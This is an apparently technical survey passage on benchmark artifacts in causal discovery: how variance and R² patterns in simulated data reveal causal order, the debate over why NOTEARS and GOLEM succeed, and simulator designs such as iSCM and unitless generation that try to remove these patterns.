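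That exception matters more than the others in practice, because a user can standardize a dataset with one line of code or receive it in unfamiliar units. All the noise variances in that comparison's linear baseline are 1, so squared error is also a sound criterion on the raw data. The good scores are valid only for data on that scale.

### Sorting by variance on non-linear data

Reisach and colleagues also tried an even cruder method on non-linear data. They sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each variable to every later one, without any regression. Each effect was a sum of smooth functions of its parents, drawn at random from a Gaussian process, plus noise of variance 1. They simulated ten datasets of 1,000 rows for each type of graph. The number in each graph type's name is again the number of arrows per variable.

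| Graph type | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| ER-4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| SF-1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| SF-4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

SID suits this method because it ignores extra arrows, so all the errors come from the order. The results varied between datasets (by ±5.7 and ±11.4 for the two ER-1 figures), but variance sorting was far better than random sorting in all four cases.

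The improvement was larger than some that researchers had reported for neural-network learners over random graphs, although the simulations were not identical. A random graph is therefore a poor reference point, since a method can beat it by a wide margin without modelling any of the functions in the data. The result does not prove that the neural-network learners exploit variance. For every simulated benchmark, Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting varsortability, including a variance-sorting baseline, and stating whether the data were standardized.

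### Why squared error follows the variances

For two variables the explanation is exact. The squared error of the graph A → B is Var(A) + Var(B|A), where the second term is the variance that remains in B after regressing it on A. Writing out that term gives

MSE(A → B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − Cov(A, B)² / Var(A)

The reversed graph has the same first two terms, but its last term has Var(B) in the denominator. Squared error therefore always favours the arrow into the higher-variance variable, whichever variable is the cause.

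With more variables, a continuous learner does not compare finished graphs. It changes all the weights together from an empty start, so Reisach and colleagues looked at what happens in the first steps. In the two-variable example above, the initial gradient is the same for both directions, because it depends only on the covariance. NOTEARS therefore moves the weights of A → B and B → A to the same value a, and chooses the a that minimizes the total squared error:

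Var(B − aA) + Var(A − aB) = (2 − 2a + a²) + (1 − 2a + 2a²) = 3 − 4a + 3a²

The minimum is at a = 2/3. Considered separately, the best weight is 1 for A → B and 0.5 for B → A. The shared value is too small for the arrow into the high-variance variable and too large for the other, so the next gradient step increases the weight of A → B and decreases the weight of B → A. The loop constraint then removes the weaker arrow, which here is the incorrect one, B → A.

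After standardization, both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.71. The first step sets both weights to 0.71, the best value for each direction separately, and changing either weight then has the same effect on squared error.

In GOLEM-NV, the initial gradient favors the opposite direction. The gradient for each arrow is the covariance divided by the residual variance of the variable the arrow points to. At the start, it is 1/2 for A → B and 1/1 for B → A, twice as strong for the wrong arrow. If varsortability is high, GOLEM-NV therefore tends to start in the anti-causal direction. Standardization makes the two gradients equal, which fits the improvement that Reisach and colleagues measured. The unequal gradients also explain how a score-equivalent learner can depend on scale, since they favor one graph at the start even though both graphs have the same final score.

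For larger graphs, Reisach and colleagues proved that after a sufficiently small first gradient step on squared error, the residual variances are in the same order as the marginal variances. In their experiments, they observed that gradients tended to be larger for arrows into variables with high residual variance. When varsortability is high, most of these arrows point in the causal direction.

The researchers explicitly call it a conjecture that these first steps largely determine the final graph. They describe their gradient arguments as heuristic and preliminary, and note that the implementations differ. NOTEARS takes a large first step, after which the residual variances may no longer follow the marginal ones, while GOLEM takes small steps. They expect a full explanation to be specific to each algorithm. The collapse of NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV does not depend on this conjecture, because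 a change of scale can alter which graph has the lowest squared error. The conjecture matters more for GOLEM-NV, whose criterion ranks graphs the same way on every scale.

### The objection from Ng, Huang and Zhang

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, question whether high varsortability is what makes the learners work on raw data, though they do not contest the drop after standardization. Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang had co-written the GOLEM paper. The 2023 paper restates the 2021 paper's wording as two claims. The first is that learners that assume equal noise variances (NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV) perform well when varsortability is high, and the second is that GOLEM-NV does too.

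#### Equal noise variances

The two-variable argument does not extend to three variables. In one counterexample, A causes B with weight 0.5 and C with weight 1, B causes C with weight 0.5, and the noise variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The marginal variances are then 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53, so varsortability is 1 and sorting by variance gives the correct order.

The squared error of the true graph is the sum of the noise variances, which is 2. Reversing the arrow between B and C lowers the total to 1.92, with 0.5 from A, 0.75 from C after regression on A, and 0.67 from B after regression on A and C. In 100 simulations with a million rows each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search over all graphs returned the graph with the reversed arrow. Ng and colleagues call this structure completely incorrect, though two of its three arrows point the right way.

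Ng and colleagues proved that such cases fill a region of the parameter space, whereas violations of faithfulness require an exact cancellation. The weights and noise scales in the example are within the range of the standard recipe, so a benchmark could contain graphs like this one.

They also proved that squared error can identify the right graph when varsortability is low. In a chain of d variables, it can do so with a varsortability of only 2/d, which approaches zero as d grows. The chain A → B → C from the previous section's comparison with Park's algorithm is a small example, with a varsortability of 2/3 because C has less variance than B. The true graph has a squared error of 7 and the best graph with a wrong order has 7.19, so least squares finds the correct order, while sorting by variance does not.

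Ng and colleagues propose a different explanation based on the noise ratio, the largest noise variance in the model divided by the smallest. Loh and Bühlmann proved that least squares finds the true graph if this ratio is close enough to 1. Standardization divides each noise variance by the variable's marginal variance, which can push the ratio far outside the range their theorem covers. In simulated Gaussian models with 50 variables, an average degree of 4 and initially equal noise variances, the ratio averaged 2,079 after standardization. It grew roughly exponentially with the average degree.

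To test this, they simulated Erdős–Rényi graphs with one arrow per variable and raised the noise ratio in steps from 1 to 1,024, without standardizing the data. There were 15 or 50 variables, 100 or a million rows, and 30 repetitions. NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and two discrete searches that minimize squared error all deteriorated as the ratio increased, even with a million rows. The discrete searches were too slow for 50 variables, so they ran only on the 15-variable graphs.

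The noise ratio better describes the condition least squares requires, but the growth of variance is still the source of the problem. If all noise variances are equal before standardization, the noise ratio afterwards equals the largest marginal variance divided by the smallest. In the four-variable chain of the previous section, whose variances rise from 1 to 19.70, standardization raises the ratio from 1 to 19.70. The ratio becomes so large in simulated graphs because variance builds up along the causal order.

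The experiment with increasing noise ratios does not separate the two explanations either, because very unequal noise also disturbs the order of the variables by variance. A test that could separate them would hold the noise ratio fixed while changing how well the variances match the causal order.

#### Unequal noise variances

The second statement clearly does not hold. Ng and colleagues simulated 50-variable graphs with 50 arrows, a noise ratio of 2 and a million rows, and varsortability was 0.97. When started from an empty graph, GOLEM-NV had an average SHD of 120 from the true equivalence class, worse than the 50 it would have had by returning no arrows. On the same data, PC had an SHD of 1.6 and FGES 0.6.

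This agrees with Reisach and colleagues, who had found that the same learner with the same starting point did badly on raw data, and whose gradient analysis predicted a pull in the anti-causal direction. The second statement therefore claims more than their 2021 experiments support. The paper's more general sentences about continuous learners could be read as supporting it, but its results for GOLEM-NV could not.

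GOLEM-NV did well in its original paper because of how it started. The GOLEM paper used the finished GOLEM-EV solution as the starting point, on data with a noise ratio of at most 4. Ng and colleagues tried several starting points, before and after standardization:

- From an empty graph, GOLEM-NV did badly in every setting.
- From the GOLEM-EV solution, it did well on raw data with similar noise variances, got worse as the noise ratio increased, and did badly on standardized data.
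- From the FGES solution, it did well throughout, with results close to those of FGES itself.

They conclude that the GOLEM-NV objective probably has many local minima, so the learner ends up near its starting point. More data did not help. With a noise ratio of 16, they fitted the same likelihood using five published search strategies, and all five had an SHD above 70 even with a million rows, while PC and FGES had SHDs of about 6 and 5. Newer versions of the acyclicity constraint did not help either, although they had improved learners that assume equal noise variances.

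GOLEM-NV's original scores may still have depended on variance indirectly, because its starting point came from GOLEM-EV, which minimizes squared error. When Reisach and colleagues tried that starting point on standardized data, it did not improve the results and sometimes prevented convergence.

#### A second clue in the threshold

Ng and colleagues also identified a problem unrelated to variance. The standard recipe draws weights of at least 0.5 in absolute value, and NOTEARS deletes estimated weights below 0.3. This threshold suits the recipe because it removes small false weights but keeps true ones even if they are somewhat underestimated. Comparing NOTEARS with discrete methods under these conditions may be unfair, because the choice of threshold implicitly depends on knowing how large the simulated weights are.

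One experiment on 15-variable graphs multiplied the range of the weights by factors from 0.25 to 1.25. With a million rows and weights scaled by 0.25 or 0.5, the threshold of 0.3 removed many true arrows and made every method worse. At the usual scale, NOTEARS needed a threshold of about 0.2 to perform well, which suggests that it sometimes stops at local minima with small spurious weights. GOLEM-EV recovered every graph exactly with a threshold of 0.05. Some of the published success of NOTEARS depends on both the scale of the variables and the range of the weights, neither of which a user would know.

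#### How much of the original claim survives

The benchmark findings still hold. Common simulations produce variances that nearly reveal the causal order, a method that sorts variables by variance matches NOTEARS and GOLEM on these simulations, and learners based on squared error lose most of their advantage after standardization. Ng and colleagues cite this loss as an established observation and expect it on theoretical grounds.

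The 2021 paper's strongest sentences, such as the claim that varsortability dominates the optimization, overstate the causal case. A learner that minimizes squared error can fail when varsortability is high and succeed when it is not. It is easier to defend the statistical claim that, under the usual recipe, the graph that fits best on squared error usually agrees with the order of the variances, and that both depend on a scale that standardization removes. Ng and colleagues give a counterexample in which the two disagree, but it does not establish how often this happens in a typical benchmark.

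Whether NOTEARS exploits the order of the variances or the near-equality of the noise variances, its success depends on the simulator's scale, so the dispute matters little to someone reading a published score. The two explanations differ more in their practical conclusions. Sorting by variance is only a diagnostic, while the noise-ratio explanation suggests fitting unequal noise variances properly. Ng and colleagues found that current continuous learners cannot do this reliably.

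### The same shortcut in time series

In time-series data, time order fixes the direction of arrows between time steps, since a variable today cannot cause another variable yesterday. Sorting by variance can therefore only affect arrows between variables at the same time step. *Composable Causality* tested how much this matters on nine small graphs with four, six or eight variables. Each series had 1,000 time steps, the noise variance was 1 for every variable, and the weights had absolute values between 0.3 and 0.8.

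The researchers compared DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, with sortnregress and the random-order control. All three could use earlier values of any variable as possible causes. The score is F1, which combines the share of returned arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. The averages cover ten random noise draws per graph:

| Data | Varsortability | DYNOTEARS | sortnregress | Random order |
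|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Standardized | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On raw data, DYNOTEARS scored 0.20 above a random order, and sorting by variance scored 0.14 above it. After standardization, DYNOTEARS was only 0.03 above the random order, and its lead over the best competing discovery method fell from 0.23 to 0.05. In one example with the same graph, weights and noise, its F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.44. Retuning DYNOTEARS for the standardized data recovered less than 0.01, so outdated settings do not explain the drop.

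Standardization changed F1 by more than 0.05 in six of the benchmark's nine data variants, which have features such as missing values, trends or seasonal cycles. The largest drop, from 0.79 to 0.46, was on seasonal data.

Standardization did not change the scores of three scale-invariant methods: PCMCI with a partial-correlation test (a relative of PC for time series), VARLiNGAM (which exploits non-Gaussian noise), and a classical Granger test of whether one series helps predict another. Standardization can therefore change the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

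The random-order control had an F1 of 0.79 without any information about the order within a time step, because most arrows in these graphs run from earlier to later values. The average loss was not larger because the shortcut could affect only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph.

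## The R² pattern that survives standardization

Standardization gives every variable the same variance but leaves the correlations between variables unchanged, and in simulated data these correlations also tend to follow the causal order. Reisach and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a rule for inferring the direction of the arrows in a standardized chain.

In the earlier chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, with weights of 1.5 and noise variances of 1, the variances rise from 1 to 19.70. Since every variable has the same noise variance, noise accounts for 100% of the variance of X₁, 31% of X₂, 12% of X₃ and 5% of X₄. The rest of the variance comes from each variable's parent, so the correlations between neighbours rise along the chain, from 0.83 to 0.94 to 0.97. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation does not change these correlations.

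If the chain went on to a tenth variable, noise would make up 0.04% of its variance, so after standardization it would be almost an exact copy of the ninth. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls such downstream relations effectively deterministic. Its example is a simulated chain of five variables with correlations of 0.75, 0.86, 0.98 and 0.98 between neighbours.

### Orienting a standardized chain

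The 2021 rule assumes that the analyst knows the variables form a chain and which ones are neighbours, but not which end is the cause. The analyst regresses each variable on its neighbour, in both directions, and picks the direction in which the coefficients grow. On standardized data each coefficient equals the correlation between the two neighbours, so with three variables the arrows should point from the weaker correlation towards the stronger one. For longer chains, the analyst compares every pair of correlations and picks the direction in which more pairs increase than decrease.

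Reisach and colleagues tested this rule on 4,000 simulated chains for each combination of length and weight range, with 1,000 rows of standardized data per chain. It chose the correct direction this often:

| Absolute weights | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

Guessing would give between 48% and 52%. The rule also beat chance, by a smaller margin, on chains whose weights the researchers had shrunk to keep the variances comparable. It reached 57% for three variables and 69% for ten at the widest weight range.

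The two directions of a chain are Markov equivalent, so no method can tell them apart in general. For example, a chain from X₄ to X₁ with weights of 2, 0.8 and 0.5 and noise standard deviations of 2, 0.92, 1.21 and 1.17 would have the same correlations as the four-variable chain above. These values are all within the standard recipe's ranges, but they have to be chosen to fit, with weights that shrink along the chain, while the forward chain needs no such tuning. The rule works because independent draws from the recipe produce rising correlations more often than falling ones.

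### R² and R²-sortability

Correlations between neighbours are only useful if the analyst already knows who the neighbours are. To order the variables of an arbitrary graph, the analyst needs one number per variable. The natural choice is the share of a variable's variance that comes from its causes, but computing it requires knowing the causes. Reisach and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute in 2023, the share that all the other variables together can explain:

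R²ₜ = 1 − Var(Xₜ − E[Xₜ | all other variables]) / Var(Xₜ)

R² comes from an ordinary linear regression of each variable on all the others. The causes are among the predictors, so R² is at least the share of variance explained by the causes. R² can be larger because a variable's effects also help predict it. A change of units multiplies the explained variance and the total variance by the same factor, so R² is the same on raw, standardized and arbitrarily rescaled data.

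R²-sortability has the same formula as varsortability, with R² in place of the variance, and its values have the same meaning. Unlike varsortability, it does not change when the data are rescaled.

With only two variables, the R² of each is their squared correlation, so the two values are always equal. R²-sortability is therefore exactly 0.5 for a single arrow A → B, and the pattern can appear only with three or more variables.

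#### Calculation for the four-variable chain

The R² values come from the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. Its t-th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the variance that remains in Xₜ after a regression on all the other variables, so

R²ₜ = 1 − 1 / (Var(Xₜ) · (Σ⁻¹)ₜₜ)

For standardized variables, Var(Xₜ) is 1 and drops out. In a linear model, Σ⁻¹ = (I − W)D⁻¹(I − W)ᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. For the chain this gives

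```
 3.25  −1.5    0      0
−1.5    3.25  −1.5    0
 0     −1.5    3.25  −1.5
 0      0     −1.5    1
```

Each diagonal entry is the reciprocal of the variable's own noise variance plus, for each of its direct effects, the squared weight divided by that effect's noise variance. This gives 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 for the first three variables and 1 for X₄, which has no effects.

| Variable | Variance | Diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ | Product | R² |
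|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.69 |
| X₂ | 3.25 | 3.25 | 10.56 | 0.91 |
| X₃ | 8.31 | 3.25 | 27.02 | 0.96 |
| X₄ | 19.70 | 1 | 19.70 | 0.95 |

R² increases in five of the six cause-effect pairs and decreases from X₃ to X₄, so R²-sortability is 5/6, or 0.83.

In a linear chain of four variables, R² cannot increase along the whole causal order, because X₃ always has a higher R² than X₄. X₄ depends on the rest of the chain only through X₃, so its R² is the squared correlation of the two. X₄ alone predicts X₃ equally well, and X₂ adds further information about X₃. By the same reasoning, in any graph, a variable with one cause and no effects cannot have a higher R² than its cause.

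The calculation shows that R² rises with a variable's variance, which favours variables late in the causal order, and with its number of effects, which favours early ones. Variance has the stronger influence in the usual simulations, but it need not. The 2023 paper gives an example with four variables, each of which causes all later ones. All variances are 1, and each variable after the first gets half of its variance from its causes. The R² values in causal order are 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.50, so sorting by increasing R² almost exactly reverses the causal order. R²-sortability is 0.05. (Reisach and colleagues print 1/22 because they count two paths of the same length separately, unlike in their main definition.) A value near 0 is as informative about the order as a value near 1, as long as the analyst knows which to expect.

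### R²-SortnRegress

The algorithm that exploits this pattern differs from sortnregress only in the sorting criterion:

1. Regress each variable on all the others and record its R².
2. Sort the variables by increasing R².
3. Regress each variable on those before it and keep the non-zero coefficients as arrows, as in sortnregress.

For d variables this takes d regressions to find the order and d − 1 to find the arrows.

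With enough data from the four-variable chain, the order is X₁, X₂, X₄, X₃. The regression of X₂ on X₁ gives the correct arrow with weight 1.5. The regression for X₄ leaves out X₃, which comes later in the order, so the coefficient of X₂ includes X₃'s influence and is 2.25. The regression of X₃ on the other three gives coefficients of 0.46 for both X₂ and X₄ and zero for X₁. The estimated graph has the arrows X₁ → X₂, X₂ → X₃, X₂ → X₄ and X₄ → X₃. Deleting the third and reversing the fourth gives the true graph, so the SHD is 2. The SID is also 2 out of a possible 12, since the only wrong predictions are those about the effects of X₃ and X₄ on each other.

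### The condition on the weights

When does R² approach 1 along a chain? Reisach and colleagues found that it depends on the distribution of the weights. Let V be a weight drawn from that distribution. If

0 < E[log|V|] < ∞

then the R² of the last variable converges to 1 with probability 1 as the chain gets longer. The result assumes that the weights are independent draws from one distribution, and that the noise standard deviations are independent draws from a bounded range of positive numbers, as in the standard recipe.

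The argument has three steps for a chain from X₀ to X_p with weights w₁, …, w_p and noise standard deviations σ₀, …, σ_p. First, every noise term in the chain adds to the variance of X_p, so this variance is at least as large as the contribution of X₀ alone:

Var(X_p) ≥ σ₀² w₁² w₂² ⋯ w_p²

Second, this product diverges if E[log|V|] is positive. Its logarithm is twice the sum S = log|w₁| + … + log|w_p|, and S/p approaches E[log|V|] by the law of large numbers, so S grows without limit and so does the variance. Third, X_{p−1} is one of the predictors of X_p, so the R² of X_p is at least the share of variance that X_{p−1} explains alone, which is 1 − σ_p²/Var(X_p). This share tends to 1 because σ_p² stays bounded while Var(X_p) grows without limit.

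The second step of the published proof replaces the product of squares with the sum of logarithms, S, and states that Var(X_p) ≥ σ₀²S. This bound is correct because the product equals e^(2S), which is larger than S for every value of S, but it is very loose. In the four-variable chain, S is 1.22, the product is 11.39 and the variance is 19.70. The sum grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, while the product grows exponentially. Either one is enough to prove that the variance diverges, but the sum doesn't show how quickly.

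For weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, E[log|V|] is about 0.16, so the standard recipe meets the condition. With a lower limit of 0.5, the upper limit has to be above roughly 1.6, so 1.5 is slightly too low. If all weights are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the expectation is negative.

The condition is sufficient for R² to approach 1, but R² can still reflect the causal order when the condition doesn't hold. In a four-variable chain with weights of 0.7 and noise variances of 1, the R² values in causal order are 0.33, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.46, and R²-sortability is 0.67. In a longer chain of this kind, R² levels off at about 0.66 for the variables in the middle. The differences between these values are too small to sort the variables reliably in a finite sample.

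The same quantity matters for methods that do not sort by R². Standardizing a long chain after simulating it leaves the late variables with almost no noise of their own. Reisach and colleagues argue that such data effectively no longer come from an additive noise model, even though the benchmark was meant to test methods on such models.

### Results on 1,000 standardized models

The main experiment of the 2023 paper used 500 Erdős–Rényi and 500 scale-free graphs, each with 20 variables and 40 arrows. The noise was Gaussian with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. The main text gives the range of absolute weights as 0.5 to 1, but the appendix gives 0.5 to 2 for the same experiment, with the matching expectation of 0.16, so the experiment probably used the wider range. The researchers drew 1,000 rows from each model and standardized them.

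They compared R²-SortnRegress with PC, FGES and the random-order control. The original sortnregress reduces to this control on standardized data. As in 2021, they oriented the edges that PC and FGES left undirected in those methods' favour. They measured SID and plotted it against R²-sortability, averaging over models with similar R²-sortability.

On Erdős–Rényi graphs, R²-SortnRegress beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was close to 1, the method beat PC and matched or beat FGES. On scale-free graphs, R²-sortability was generally higher, and R²-SortnRegress beat both PC and FGES for all but the lowest R²-sortability values. At the highest values, it came close to the performance of sortnregress on raw data.

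Measured by SHD, the method also improved as R²-sortability increased, but it did less well relative to the other methods. Reisach and colleagues take this as a sign that it finds a good causal order and then adds unnecessary arrows that SID does not penalize.

R²-sortability varies widely between models around these averages. For Erdős–Rényi graphs, the distribution is roughly symmetric and extends down to about 0.25, so on some models sorting by R² tends to give the wrong causal order. For scale-free graphs, values start at about 0.65 and most lie near the upper end. A published average over both graph types therefore depends on the proportion of each in the benchmark. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting R²-sortability for benchmarks and including R²-SortnRegress as a baseline, since the same score is less impressive at an R²-sortability of 0.95 than at 0.5.

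The R² pattern is weaker evidence against existing methods than the 2021 results were. In 2021, standardizing the data removed the order by variance, and NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV then failed. R² depends on the correlations, which every method needs, so no equivalent of standardization removes the pattern without changing the rest of the data. The 2023 experiments show that a crude method can exploit the pattern, but the researchers leave open whether PC, FGES or other learners also benefit from it.

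#### Smaller weights

To test whether small weights solve the problem, Reisach and colleagues repeated the experiment with absolute weights between 0.1 and 0.5, for which E[log|V|] is about −1.29. R²-sortability fell overall, and R²-SortnRegress performed worse on Erdős–Rényi graphs, though it still beat PC and came closer to FGES when R²-sortability was close to 1. On scale-free graphs, R²-sortability remained mostly above 0.5, and R²-SortnRegress beat all the other methods on many of the models.

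Small weights also make long causal paths nearly undetectable. The influence of one variable on another along a path is the product of the path's weights, which quickly approaches zero as the path gets longer. With five weights of 0.3, for example, the product is 0.002. A benchmark with small weights is therefore harder for reasons unrelated to R².

#### Graph size, density and noise

Another set of simulations varied the number of variables and the weight distribution, with an average of two parents per variable and 50 models for each combination. The researchers chose the upper limit of the weights so that E[log|V|] ranged from about −1 to 2.5. R²-sortability was consistently higher for larger E[log|V|]. It also grew with graph size, at a slowing rate, and grew faster in scale-free graphs. The average was above 0.5 in every setting, including those with a negative expectation, so the condition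 for chains is not a threshold in graphs where variables have several parents.

R²-sortability also depends on density. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with 50 variables, it was high unless either the weights or the average number of parents was very low. Sparse graphs probably have lower R²-sortability partly because they contain many variables with a single cause and no effects, which can never have a higher R² than their cause. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* also finds that R²-sortability increases with density in standardized data. In scale-free graphs, R²-sortability was close to 1 across all the weights and densities that Reisach and colleagues tried.

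Very dense Erdős–Rényi graphs with large weights seemed to be an exception, with somewhat lower values. The researchers suspect a measurement problem, because many R² values in these graphs are too close to 1 to be ordered correctly with 1,000 rows and limited numerical precision.

The shape of the noise distribution made no visible difference, but the distribution of the noise scales did. In tests with weights between 0.5 and 2, R²-sortability averaged about 0.8 in most settings but fell to about 0.65 when the noise standard deviations were drawn from an exponential distribution. Because that distribution has no upper limit, a variable late in the causal order occasionally gets enough noise of its own to lower its R², even if it inherits a lot of variance from its causes. R²-SortnRegress also did worse in this setting, while in the others its SID was similar to that of FGES.

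R²-sortability and varsortability were close in most of these simulations and almost identical in scale-free graphs. They differed most in Erdős–Rényi graphs with very small weights or very few parents. This fits the explanation that both arise because variance builds up along the causal order while the noise stays in a fixed range.

### R² as an identifiability assumption

The strongest practical objection to sorting by variance is that units are arbitrary, and this objection does not apply to R². Kugler and colleagues treat R²-sortability, like varsortability, as a possible identifiability assumption, and ask why researchers work to remove sortability from benchmarks when they could exploit it. However, the assumption needs some support from outside the data. The four-variable chain has an R²-sortability of 5/6 and its reversal has one of 1/6, but both fit the same correlations perfectly,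 so the data do not favour either value.

Reisach and colleagues suggest that domain knowledge, such as the typical strength of causal effects or the density of the graph, could help researchers decide when to rely on the pattern. Their example from outside simulation, the immune-cell data, has an R²-sortability of 0.82, but one dataset cannot establish what is typical.

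## Simulators built to remove these patterns

Variance that accumulates along the causal order causes both the variance pattern and the R² pattern, and simulator designers have tried to prevent this accumulation at several stages of the simulation. Some rescale the finished data, some rescale the weights beforehand, some rescale each variable as it is generated, and others replace the procedure for choosing weights and noise. All of these methods keep the usual random graphs, and the structure of those graphs itself reveals much of the causal order.

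### Rescaling the finished data

Standardizing every column at the end of the simulation sets varsortability to 0.5 and leaves R²-sortability unchanged. The standardized columns also follow a linear model, in which each weight is the original weight times the standard deviation of the cause, divided by that of the effect. In the four-variable chain, every weight is 1.5 and every noise variance is 1 before standardization. Afterwards, the weights equal the correlations between neighbours, which rise along the chain while the noise variances shrink.

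*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* proves that someone who knows the recipe can use this to orient arrows that independence tests leave open. Suppose X₁ → X₂ → X₃ has weights a and b, and all noise variances are 1. The correlations between neighbours are then

a / √(a² + 1) and b√(a² + 1) / √(b²(a² + 1) + 1)

The correlation between X₂ and X₃ is larger in absolute value than the one between X₁ and X₂ exactly when b² > a²/(a² + 1), which always holds if |b| ≥ 1. In the reversed chain, X₃ → X₂ → X₁, weights of that size make the correlation between X₁ and X₂ the larger one. If all weights are known to be larger than 1 in absolute value, comparing the two correlations therefore rules out one of the chains. If X₁ → X₂ → X₃ remains, the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ is also still possible. Both contain the arrow X₂ → X₃, so only the direction of the arrow between X₁ and X₂ is in doubt.

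The theorem extends this to forests, which are graphs with no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows. If the noise variances are equal and all weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, the correlations determine the direction of all but at most one arrow in each connected group of undecided arrows. The standard recipe does not quite meet these conditions, since a third of its weights are smaller than 1 in absolute value, but it comes close enough that the rule comparing neighbouring correlations finds the direction of most long chains.

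### Rescaling the weights beforehand

In 2020, Joris Mooij and colleagues proposed fixing the scale before generating any data. Their method, as described in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025), starts with random weights and noise of variance 1, then divides each variable's noise and incoming weights by √(1 + Σw²), where the sum runs over the variable's parents. This is the standard deviation the variable would have if its parents were independent and had variance 1.

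However, parents are often correlated. If A → B, A → C and B → C all have weight 1 before rescaling, B has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with A. The variance of C is then (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.71 + 1)/3 = 1.47, or 0.53 if the weight of B → C is −1. The method weakens the link between variance and causal order but does not remove it.

Chandler Squires and colleagues (2022) accounted for correlations between parents and added a stricter rule: parents must explain exactly half of the variance of every variable that has parents. Variances then carry no information about the causal order, but R² tends to fall along that order about as strongly as it rises under the standard recipe. The four-variable example in the previous section, with an R²-sortability of 0.05, follows this rule. Because parents explain the same share of each variable's variance, differences in R² come mainly from a variable's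 effects, and early variables have more effects. The rule also excludes any system in which some variables are noisier than others.

### Rescaling each variable during the simulation

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that compute each variable from its parents and noise. The internally standardized version, iSCM, adds one operation to each equation:

xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ x̃ⱼ + Nᵢ, then x̃ᵢ = xᵢ / √Var(xᵢ)

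The simulator draws weights and noise in the usual way and computes the variables in causal order, standardizing each one before using it to compute later ones. Only the standardized values x̃ enter the dataset. In the chain with weights of 1.5, every variable after the first has a variance of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 before rescaling, so every step has an effective weight of 0.83, and noise accounts for 0.31 of the variance. The R² values in causal order are 0.69, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.69, and R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

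For any linear iSCM with equal noise variances σ², at most m parents per variable and no weight larger than w in absolute value, *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* proves that

share of variance explained by causes ≤ 1 − σ² / (m²w² + σ²)

The term m²w² is the largest variance that m parents can contribute, reached when they are perfectly correlated. The bound does not depend on graph size, so a long chain alone cannot make late variables copies of their parents. But the bound rises quickly with the number of parents. With w = 2 and σ² = 1, it is 0.80 for one parent and 0.98 for four.

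The paper also proves that, for forests with Gaussian noise of equal variance, knowing how the data were generated no longer helps to distinguish graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. Reversing arrows within the class while keeping each link's weight does not change the distribution the iSCM produces. For example, with weights of 1 and 2, the two chains and the fork all have correlations of 0.71 and 0.89 between linked variables. The result does not extend to all graphs, and the paper gives a counterexample with three variables that are all linked.

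This design can weaken correlations between distant variables. In a ten-variable chain with weights of 1.5, the correlation between the first and last variable is 0.75 under the standard recipe and 0.19 in an iSCM. Kugler and colleagues argue that internal standardization confines the effective weights to a smaller range, closer to violations of faithfulness, so real dependences are harder to distinguish from zero. They conjecture that removing one artifact always introduces another. Herman and colleagues object that the ratio of each weight to the noise standard deviation is limited to absolute values between 0.5 and 2. They also object that standardizing a finite sample does not give a variance of exactly 1, but for linear models the iSCM paper includes an algorithm that computes the exact scale.

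### Drawing the distribution first

Simulators usually set the weights and noise first, and these determine the correlations. Bryan Andrews and Erich Kummerfeld reverse this order by adapting the onion method, a way of drawing random correlation matrices, to DAGs. As Herman and colleagues describe it, the adapted method draws uniformly from the joint distributions that a given graph allows, then draws a model that could have produced the result. It aims to cover all possible correlation structures, so there is no accumulated variance to correct afterwards. The designer has no direct control over the weights, because they have to fit the distribution.

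### Unitless generation

Herman and colleagues first ask which properties of a simulated system could be physical. In the chain X → Y → Z with weights and noise variances of 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A researcher who never measured X would have an equally valid model, Y → Z, in which the variances are still 2 and 3. The number of ancestors a variable has in a model therefore depends on which variables the researcher measures, and the variable's variance should not depend on that number. The share of its variance explained by its causes can reasonably depend on its parents in the model. Leaving out X removes Y's only parent and lowers this share for Y from 1/2 to 0, but the share for Z remains 2/3.

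They derive three requirements from such examples. A simulator should be unitless, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every variable. It should be Markov-consistent, which means that the distribution of a variable's weights and noise, up to a common factor, depends only on its number of parents. It should also be unrestricted, so that the ratio between the variance from one parent and the variance from noise can take any positive value. Their algorithm goes through the variables in causal order and does the following for a variable with d parents:

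1. Draw d weights from a normal distribution and rescale them so that their squares add up to r², where r is the d-th root of a uniform random number between 0 and 1.
2. Set the noise variance to 1 − r².
3. Compute the variable's actual variance from these weights and the parents' correlations, and divide the weights and the noise by its square root.

The first step picks a point uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. On average r² is d/(d + 2), so if the parents are uncorrelated, one parent explains about a third of the variance and four explain about two thirds. The third step corrects for correlated parents. If two parents have a correlation of 0.5 and the first step gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the noise variance is 0.48 and the total variance is 1.24 before the correction. The third step changes the weights to 0.54 and 0.36 and the noise variance to 0.39.

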